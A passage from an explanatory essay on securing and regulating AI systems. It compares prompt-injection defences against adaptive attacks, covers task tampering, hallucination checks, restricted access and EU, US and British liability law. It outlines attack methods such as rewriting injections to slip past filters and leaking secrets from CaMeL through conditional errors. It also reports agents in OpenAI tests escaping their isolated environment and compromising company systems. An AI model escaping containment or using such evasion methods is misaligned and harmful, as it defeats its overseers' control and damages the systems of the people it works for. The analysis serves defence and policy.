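The protection doesn't make the agent less useful when a few numbers or dates contain everything it needs. But bug reports often explain the problem in words, and the protected programming agent received only details such as the type of bug and the relevant files and line numbers.

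The zeros come from the design, so they don't depend on how well the attacks were written, but each covers only one task. The scheduling agent copies a meeting's description from the email into the user's calendar without reading it, but it reads the calendar when it arranges the next meeting. Instructions hidden in the description could reach the agent then, unless the designer also keeps it from reading such descriptions.

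### Security and lost usefulness under attack

Defences inside the model looked strong until Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether a defence outside the model would also fail against adapted attacks. The defence was Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permitted actions. A language model writes the list and may extend it while the agent works, so the researchers tried to make that model permit the harmful action.

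Standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% of the time with it. The adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time against Progent. It probably did worse than the standard attacks because the disguise it used on the list-writing model made it less persuasive to the agent. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that the result may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They used one small model, one attack template and eight user tasks from each of three applications, and their company builds security tools on the same principle. Progent also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45% to about 26%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

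*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested ten defences against a stronger attacker, an AI model that rewrote each injection over six rounds using only each version's success rate as feedback. The attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time against undefended agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard, a filter that had blocked all the standard attacks, let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones, while Progent let through 7.7%. A filter has to recognise an injection, and an attacker can keep rewriting it until it looks like ordinary text. Progent and CaMeL restrict what the agent does, so rewording the injection helps the attacker much less.

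CaMeL was the most effective defence overall in these tests, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. How much usefulness is lost depends heavily on the task. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. But *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing new information. On *AgentDyn*'s own 60 tasks, which all require this, the usefulness of CaMeL and other defences that rely on an initial plan dropped severely.

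Some of this loss is deliberate. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper by researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that recommends designs which prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Developers can avoid other losses with preparation. CaMeL's planner writes its program before any tool has returned output, so it needs the output formats in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that the tool descriptions had to include these formats for the system to be reasonably useful, and that developers need to add them only once for each set of tools.

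Borrowing only part of a design may bring no benefit. *INFUSE* (2026) describes a test of simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent that checked an agent's commands just before they ran. Neither version measurably reduced the success of attacks on five models. The finding covers only these adaptations, but it suggests that developers who add a checkpoint to an existing agent may not get the security of the full system.

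### False content without instructions

The attacker's false address for Bob is an example of what *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) calls task tampering. In one of the paper's 90 cases, an agent has to settle a buyer's complaint about a damaged item. The authorised refund in the platform's records is $899.99, but the buyer's evidence puts it at $1,074.99. Issuing a refund is already part of the agent's task, so the attacker only needs to change the amount.

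Zhang and colleagues define an injection by the authority of its source instead of its wording. The buyer's statement counts as an attack because the user had told the agent to take the amount from the platform's records. If the user had asked only why the buyer wanted a refund, a false reason would be misinformation, and the agent would need independent evidence to detect it.

They tested several defences on five models, with these average results:

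| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| Removing suspected injections (part of a system called DRIFT) | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent barely helped, because a refund is a permitted action and the correct amount becomes known only while the agent is working. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks by requiring amounts and recipients to come from trusted sources, which cut attack success by a factor of 13. But it also cut task completion by a factor of seven, so attacks probably failed in part because the agent seldom finished any task.

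Removing suspected injections gave the best compromise, but attacks that stated what the agent should do still succeeded 2.4% of the time, and those that made false claims about the current situation succeeded 12.1% of the time. Few of these attacks were adapted to the defences, so a determined attacker might do better.

Controls on an agent's actions also don't protect its answers from manipulation. A poisoned web page can make an agent write a misleading summary without using any tool, and Debenedetti and colleagues explicitly excluded this problem from CaMeL's aims. They also showed that an attacker can leak data from CaMeL indirectly, for example by making the program stop with an error only when a secret has a certain value. CaMeL also doesn't solve the problem of tasks that consist of following instructions from outside sources.

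Containment can also fail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which agents running with reduced safeguards in OpenAI's internal tests escaped their isolated environment through shared infrastructure. They then compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper argues that developers should assume the model may attack the software that confines it.

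### Checking answers for hallucinations

Guarding against hallucination requires checking what a model writes, because a false statement can do harm even if the model has no access to tools. The simplest check compares the answer with its sources. For a legal brief, a program can look up each cited decision in a database and confirm that any quoted words appear in it. This would catch the invented decisions in *Mata v. Avianca*, though it would also flag some genuine decisions that the database lacks. It is much harder to check automatically whether a real decision supports the lawyer's argument or is still good law.

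Formal verification gives a stronger guarantee where someone can state precisely what a correct answer is. As with proof-carrying code, the model has to supply a proof, and a proof checker rejects any hallucinated step. The weak point is the specification the model has to prove it has met, which may omit something the developer wants. If a developer asks for a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that each item in the output must be no smaller than the one before, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. The developer also has to specify that the output contains the same items as the input. Nobody can write such a specification for a question such as why trade talks collapsed.

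Most other work depends on human review, which is less reliable than people tend to assume. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

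The experiment included far more wrong suggestions than a good system would make, and reviewers may become even less attentive when errors are rare. The court records also suggest that human review is unreliable, since every lawyer who filed an invented citation was responsible for checking it. Prompt injections can also be hard to judge. Two annotators who checked Zhang and colleagues' draft cases disagreed in about 15% of them on whether the user's request settled which source the agent should trust.

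Suppose a model makes errors in 2% of 10,000 reports, and a reviewer catches 160 of those 200 errors and misses 40. Whether that is good enough depends on the reviewer's 80% catch rate, a figure few organisations know for their own reviewers. They could measure it by adding known errors to the reports and counting how many the reviewer finds. They could also ask reviewers to reach their own conclusion before seeing the model's, although this loses much of the time the model was meant to save.

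### Restricting access to the most capable models

When a jailbreak succeeds, the harm depends on what the model can do and who is using it. Developers can limit that harm by keeping their most dangerous capabilities from the general public, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations. This reduces the number of attackers but doesn't make the model harder to jailbreak. If one person in a million wants to cause serious harm and can find a jailbreak, a service with 100 million users would have about 100 such people. A programme with 10,000 users would probably have none, even without vetting.

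Vetting also makes it easier to investigate misuse and withdraw access. It lets the developer relax the safeguards for people with a legitimate need, who would otherwise face the refusals that a wide safety margin like Fable 5's causes. But organisations that don't qualify lose out, as Moussouris objected.

A determined state may still gain access to a restricted model, as the White House reportedly suspected had happened with Mythos. It could steal an employee's login or infiltrate an approved organisation. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid login gives access to a system but does not establish which actions its holder has authorised. A prompt injection could also hijack an approved organisation's own agent, letting the attacker use a model they would not have been given. Restricted access therefore works best with limits on each user's actions and some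 monitoring, and it can't work for a model whose weights are public.

### Redundant sensors

A car that relies on a camera alone has no protection if an altered sign fools its classifier. Engineers can add a second source of information that the alteration doesn't affect. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can detect an obstacle that the camera misses, but it can't normally read the number on a speed-limit sign. A digital map of speed limits is more useful for signs, and checking the camera's reading against one would have exposed the error in McAfee's demonstration on two Teslas. The map will sometimes be wrong too, for example near roadworks, so the car needs a safe rule for disagreements, such as obeying the lower limit.

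If a camera and a lidar each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in a million. But fog or an unusual object may affect both sensors, and an attacker will look for something that does. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues designed objects that driving systems using both sensors failed to detect. A second sensor makes an attack harder, but the one-in-a-million figure doesn't hold when someone is trying to fool both.

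## Whether irreducible failure should decide what may be deployed

Containment limits the harm from many failures, but for some uses a single failure may be too many. The argument for prohibiting those uses has one premise about the technology, that no system in a certain class can be free of a certain failure, and one about the use, that it cannot tolerate that failure. It concludes that the use should not rely on systems in that class.

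The argument works only if "failure" means the same thing in both premises. A theorem may show that every language model gives a false answer to some question, but a hospital cares about false answers that reach its doctors, and the theorem may not imply that there will be any.

Even when the meanings match, the conclusion depends mostly on the premise about the use. Nobody can eliminate every failure from ladders or spreadsheets either, so if the premise about the technology were enough by itself, it would justify banning almost everything. Hallucinations that can't be eliminated are no reason to prohibit a model that recommends films. But if a use can tolerate only one failure in a million and today's systems fail once in a thousand, they are unfit for that use even if a perfect system is possible.

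A proof that a failure can't be eliminated could affect how long a ban should last. If developers might one day eliminate the failure, a regulator can let the ban lapse when they do. But a proof would justify a permanent ban only if it showed that the failure rate will always exceed what is acceptable for that use, and most of the theorems about AI failures establish no minimum rate.

### What a successful attack costs

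Suppose a company's agent pays invoices that arrive by email. Attackers send it 1,000 prompt injections a day, and 1% succeed. If ordinary software limits each payment to $50, the ten successful attacks cost the company at most $500 a day. If the limit is $20,000, they can cost $200,000 a day. The table gives the greatest average daily loss for several limits and success rates.

| Limit per payment | 1% of attacks succeed | 0.1% succeed | 0.01% succeed |
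|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $500 | $50 | $5 |
| $1,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
| $20,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

With a $20,000 limit, the developer would have to make attacks 400 times less likely to succeed to reduce the daily loss to $500. Lowering the limit to $50 would reduce the loss by the same amount and would take a minute, although someone would then have to approve the larger invoices. A company might reasonably accept losing $500 a day through an agent that saves it more than that, just as shops accept some theft. It would probably switch off an agent that lost $200,000 a day, even though the agent is equally vulnerable in both cases.

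The calculation assumes that each successful attack produces one payment. A hijacked agent might pay $50 again and again, so the company also needs a limit on the daily total.

Some harms have no such limit. Suppose that one successful attack would release toxic gas from a chemical plant, and that each attempt has only a one-in-a-million chance. Over 100,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

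1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

At 1,000 attempts a day, attackers would get that far in 100 days. After a year the chance would be about 31%.

To keep the chance of disaster over 100,000 attempts below one in 1,000, the success rate must be below about one in 100 million. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 300 million independent attempts without a success to show this with 95% confidence, and the result would apply only to attackers like those they simulated. So even if the plant's agent were safe enough, nobody could show it by testing the agent alone. Even without an impossibility theorem, this is a strong reason not to give the agent control of the valve.

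### Forbidding uses where one failure is catastrophic

People usually learn to manage a risky technology from its failures. A company that loses $500 can change its limits the next morning, but a catastrophe may leave nobody able to apply the lesson. The case for prohibition is therefore strongest where the harm is enormous and irreversible.

Yampolskiy (2020) makes a much wider argument of this kind in *On Controllability of AI*. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligent system that improves itself, and argues that people can't fully control it. He thinks the best we can hope for is "Safer AI", and that this is not good enough when humanity's survival is at stake. He accepts that simple systems, such as a program that only plays noughts and crosses, can be checked completely.

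Part of Yampolskiy's case relies on Rice's theorem. He accepts that developers could in theory get around it by designing a system with safety in mind, but thinks this unlikely in practice. He notes that a top machine-learning conference may draw 10,000 people and its safety workshop about 100. He calculates that even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as everyone else, there would be only about a 9% chance that they would build the first artificial general intelligence.

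Workshop attendance is weak evidence of who will build such a system or how. Even if a careless developer builds it, Rice's theorem implies nothing about whether that one system is safe. Yampolskiy also seems unsure how much he has shown. He states in his introduction that the control problem is not solvable, but a page later he writes that we don't know its status "with any degree of confidence".

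He quotes an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also considers advanced AI extremely dangerous. Yudkowsky points out that a claim of theoretical impossibility covers every possible design, so one counterexample would refute it. He thinks people should study the problem in detail before making such a claim, especially when the stakes are so high.

Yampolskiy's practical conclusion could still be right even though his proof fails. Someone who thought there was a 5% chance that people would lose control of a superintelligence and go extinct would have ample reason not to build it, even if a safe design were possible. Here too, the size of the possible harm matters more than whether the failure is irreducible.

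A rule about deployment might not meet this concern. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, objects that many proposed regulations ignore the technical and strategic realities of creating powerful AI safely. A check before a system goes on sale comes too late if the system can do serious damage during its developer's own tests, as OpenAI's escaped agents did on a small scale. A government that accepted Yampolskiy's argument would have to restrict development.

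For existing systems, the argument supports a much shorter list of bans. It is a good reason not to let a language model launch nuclear weapons or open the plant's valve on its own authority. It does not justify banning the same model from drafting the plant's newsletter, unless an attacker could use that task to gain control of the valve.

### Residual risk and human error

Most risky technologies stay legal because people judge them by the risk that remains after precautions. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for inspectors from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, states that risk "can never be entirely eliminated unless the activity is stopped". *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. It accepts Xu and colleagues' theorem and concludes that developers should aim to reduce and manage hallucination, not eliminate it, and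 that regulators should set safety boundaries. This advice is sensible, but it would be just as sensible without the theorem.

Residual risk has to be compared with the risk of the alternative, most obviously having a person do the job. If clerks pay 2% of fraudulent invoices and an agent pays 1%, banning the agent doubles the losses. The same applies to the chemical plant, where human operators sometimes open the wrong valve. Yampolskiy predicts that society won't tolerate a machine's mistakes even if they are rarer than a person's. This may be more than prejudice, because two workforces with the same average error rate can carry very different risks.

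If a bank has 1,000 clerks, each with an independent 1% chance of being fooled by a new trick into making a payment, about ten will be fooled, and the chance that more than 30 will be is less than one in a million. If the bank instead uses 1,000 copies of one model, and the trick fools either all of them or none, the average can still be ten, but there is then a 1% chance that all 1,000 copies make the payment. The bank would lose up to $50,000 at once if each payment were limited to $50, and up to $20 million if the limit were $20,000.

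Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Their output is partly random, and each copy sees different emails, so a trick that fools one copy may not fool them all. But copies of a model have far more in common than clerks do. An attacker can also practise on one copy before attacking the others, while a clerk who spots a fraud may warn the whole office.

*Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on responsibility for AI, describes a flaw shared by Cruise's self-driving taxis. After a collision, they could try to pull over when they should have stayed where they were. The recall report identified this as the defect in 950 vehicles. A human driver with the same habit would have endangered only the people near one car. But a developer can correct a flaw in every copy with one software change, which is much faster than retraining 950 drivers.

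A comparison with human error should therefore include errors on the worst day as well as on an average day. It should also test the model and the people against the same attackers, since a model that makes fewer errors than clerks on genuine invoices may make more on fraudulent ones.

### Judging the system instead of the model

The premise about the technology is usually about a model, while the premise about the use concerns everything around that model. The agents with $50 and $20,000 limits contain the same model, but only the one with the $20,000 limit is likely to ruin its owner financially.

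Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop this idea in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They argue that, with few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails a link to a fraudulent website. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The harmful part is the website, which is never shown to the model, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Defences outside the model work better, such as scanners that check incoming mail and lists of known malicious sites.

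They conclude that testers should ask about a model's *marginal risk*, which is how much danger it adds to what people can already do, rather than whether anyone can misuse it, because someone always can. By this standard, they judged that open-weight models added little risk from finding software vulnerabilities but a lot from producing sexual images of people without their consent. The judgement about vulnerabilities looks much weaker now, given what models such as Mythos 5 can do. The method has held up better, and the measure of capability gain in Anthropic's draft severity scale is a version of it.

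The essay is less useful as a general answer to the argument for prohibition. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly discuss misuse that requires no jailbreak, and they call jailbreaks "potentially fixable". They think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection, and they accept that studying the model makes sense when the worry is people relying on wrong legal or medical advice.

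*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to any blanket rule. It argues that some precautions belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that choosing between them takes skill. For open-weight models, for example, removing dangerous knowledge from the training data may be the only precaution that stays with the model wherever it is used.

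*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) relates the dispute to older engineering practice. Engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, which the paper calls downstream safety. For a self-driving car, that context means particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. Work on the most advanced AI models deals with what the paper calls upstream safety, meaning dangers that don't depend on one application, such as a model's ability to escape human control or explain how to make a bomb. The downstream method suits the invoice agent because its owner knows what it is for. A company that sells a general-purpose model can't list all its uses, so it has to do some of the assessment upstream.

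Judging the whole system also makes it harder to decide who should pay when something goes wrong. If safety were a property of the model, its developer would be liable whenever the model's safeguards failed. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should bear some of the cost of harmful uses, since they profit from the good ones, but say the law has no way to make them do so.

### When makers call a failure inevitable

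Developers benefit from the belief that some failures are unavoidable, because customers who accept it expect less and blame shifts to the user who didn't check the answer. Even if no model is immune to jailbreaks, that doesn't excuse a model that is easy to jailbreak. In FAR.AI's tests, finding a universal jailbreak cost $58 for one company's model and would have cost more than $14,000 for another's, if one existed at all, a difference the first company can't attribute to the nature of the technology.

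An interested party may still be right. The NCSC, which doesn't sell language models, also doubts that prompt injection can be eliminated. When someone claims that failure is inevitable, it is sensible to ask for the failure rate and compare it with the lowest anyone has achieved.

Such claims can also backfire. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) considers lawyers who blame invented citations on a "black box" that nobody could have predicted. It argues that if fabrication is a calculable consequence of how a model works, then it is a foreseeable engineering risk, and a lawyer who files the result can't claim to have been surprised. The paper bases this on its own theory of when models begin to fabricate, but the risk is foreseeable even without that theory, because more than 2,000 cases have been recorded and the problem has been in the news. The same reasoning could apply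 to the companies that sell the models.

*Unsettled Law* (2024) asks whether people who can't explain or correct a model's outputs should be allowed to deploy it. Banning them from doing so could make matters worse if the ban relied on developers to report their own failures. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the threat of lawsuits is likely to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. If admitting to an irreducible failure led to a ban, developers would have even more reason not to look for one. He concludes that lawsuits after the event are not enough, and that the government or neutral experts should check developers' work in advance.

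### What the law would do with a proof

If someone proved that no language model can be immune to prompt injection, the legal effect would depend on which of the main standards applied. None of those standards would ban language models because of the proof.

| Legal standard | Likely effect of the proof |
|---|---|
| EU rules on high-risk AI | The provider must control the risk by other means and show that what remains is acceptable |
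| US doctrine of unavoidably unsafe products | It could help the maker's defence |
| US liability for abnormally dangerous activities | It could help the victim's claim |
| British duty to reduce risk | It excuses an employer from eliminating the failure, but not from taking other precautions |

#### The EU AI Act

Apart from its bans, the AI Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An agent that only pays invoices probably isn't one. The European Commission's *Article 9* page sets out how providers of high-risk systems must manage risk. They must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". They must then, where appropriate, adopt controls for "risks that cannot be eliminated" and give users the information they need. The remaining risk, from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable".

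The Act therefore already allows for some risks being irreducible. A proof that prompt injection can't be eliminated would help a provider explain why it hadn't done so, and would oblige the provider to rely on controls such as payment limits. If the remaining risk were still unacceptable, the provider couldn't lawfully sell the system, but because of the size of the risk rather than the proof.

Article 9 covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably mitigate or eliminate. Prompt injection is covered because a provider can mitigate it, so a provider could not claim an exemption on the grounds that nobody can eliminate it. Only a risk that nobody could reasonably reduce at all would be exempt, and it would be odd to leave out that kind of risk.

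The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out a separate rule, which requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The rule names adversarial examples and requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to them "where appropriate". Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and a proof could help establish what is possible. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets the rule as testing whether the deployed system resists manipulation, so a provider could presumably meet it with a vulnerable model inside a well-designed system.

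Nobody yet knows how demanding these rules will be. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the original draft's approach to acceptable risk unworkable and recommended considering reasonableness and cost. Scholars still disagree about how far the final text does so. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies further legal problems in the rule on robustness, and *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds that the Act's definition of robustness is not specific enough.

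Technical standards should eventually supply the detail, but they are late. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), European standards bodies had published only one of them, on quality management. Partly because of the delay, the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain products the EU already regulates, such as toys.

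#### American liability law

American courts mostly deal with unsafe products after someone has been hurt. In 1965 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law strongly influence judges, proposed that sellers should pay for harm from defective products even if they had been careful. It made an exception, known as comment k, for products that nobody knows how to make safe. The best-known example is the early rabies vaccine, which could cause serious harm but protected people from a dreadful death. Such a product is not defective if its benefits justify the risk and it comes with proper warnings.

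Comment k is the legal doctrine closest to the idea of an irreducible failure, but it doesn't require proof that a product can never be made safe. It is enough that nobody currently knows how to make it safe. Courts have applied the doctrine mainly to medicines and medical devices, and applying it to AI would extend it considerably.

The doctrine also concerns the product, which a proof about models may not cover. If the maker of the invoice agent proved that its model will always be vulnerable, a customer who had lost $20,000 could still reply that the maker should have set a lower limit. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes the usual test for a defective design, under which the victim must show that a safer alternative was practical and affordable. *Operational Agency* applies this test to Cruise. Waymo and Mobileye had published designs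 in which a car comes to a safe stop after a collision. A proof that no self-driving car can avoid every accident would not have helped Cruise explain why its cars did something else.

A proof that a model's failures are unavoidable might even hurt its developer. People who carry out an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting with explosives, must pay for the harm it causes even if they were careful. When courts decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, they consider whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk, so the developer's proof would support part of the victim's case. The victim would still have to show that the danger was serious, and courts are reluctant to apply the rule to anything as common as using a chatbot. If they did apply it, the developer would have to pay for the harm but could keep selling the model.

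Ramakrishnan prefers to rely mainly on negligence, under which a developer is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, partly because this standard takes more account of an activity's benefits to others. If a model had clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance, he would let a jury hear the case without further evidence of carelessness. Under that rule, much would depend on whether developers had persuaded the public to expect failures.

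Hallucination is the hardest of the four failures to fit into product law. *Unsettled Law* explains that courts have resisted treating information as a product, so a publisher isn't normally liable under product law for a book's mistakes. The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* describes another obstacle, which is that the American Law Institute's later summary of product law defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's design. An airbag that doesn't open meets that definition, but a model that invents a court case may be running exactly as its developer built it. Courts have still begun to consider some claims about chatbots. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about a teenager's suicide, the court let a product claim proceed because it concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed.

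#### The British duty

British employers must reduce risks to health and safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a precaution only if the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. Employers must therefore sometimes pay for a precaution that costs more than it is expected to save. In the Health and Safety Executive's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not.

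This duty doesn't cover stolen money, but it would cover the chemical plant. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which concerns sites where a major accident could happen, notes that the law protects other people as well as employees. Suppose a £100,000 mechanical lock would stop the agent from opening the valve at a dangerous moment. If someone proved that the agent will always be vulnerable, the operator wouldn't have to make it invulnerable, since no one has to do the impossible. But the operator would find it harder to justify not installing the lock, because it could no longer argue that the next version of the model would make the lock unnecessary.

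Irreducible failure would matter most under a law that required employers to ensure safety absolutely. An employer using a system with such a failure could fully comply only if it stopped using the system. HSE has contrasted the British wording with laws in some EU countries that state the duty in absolute terms, but it adds that courts there can apply the duty flexibly and in proportion to the risk.
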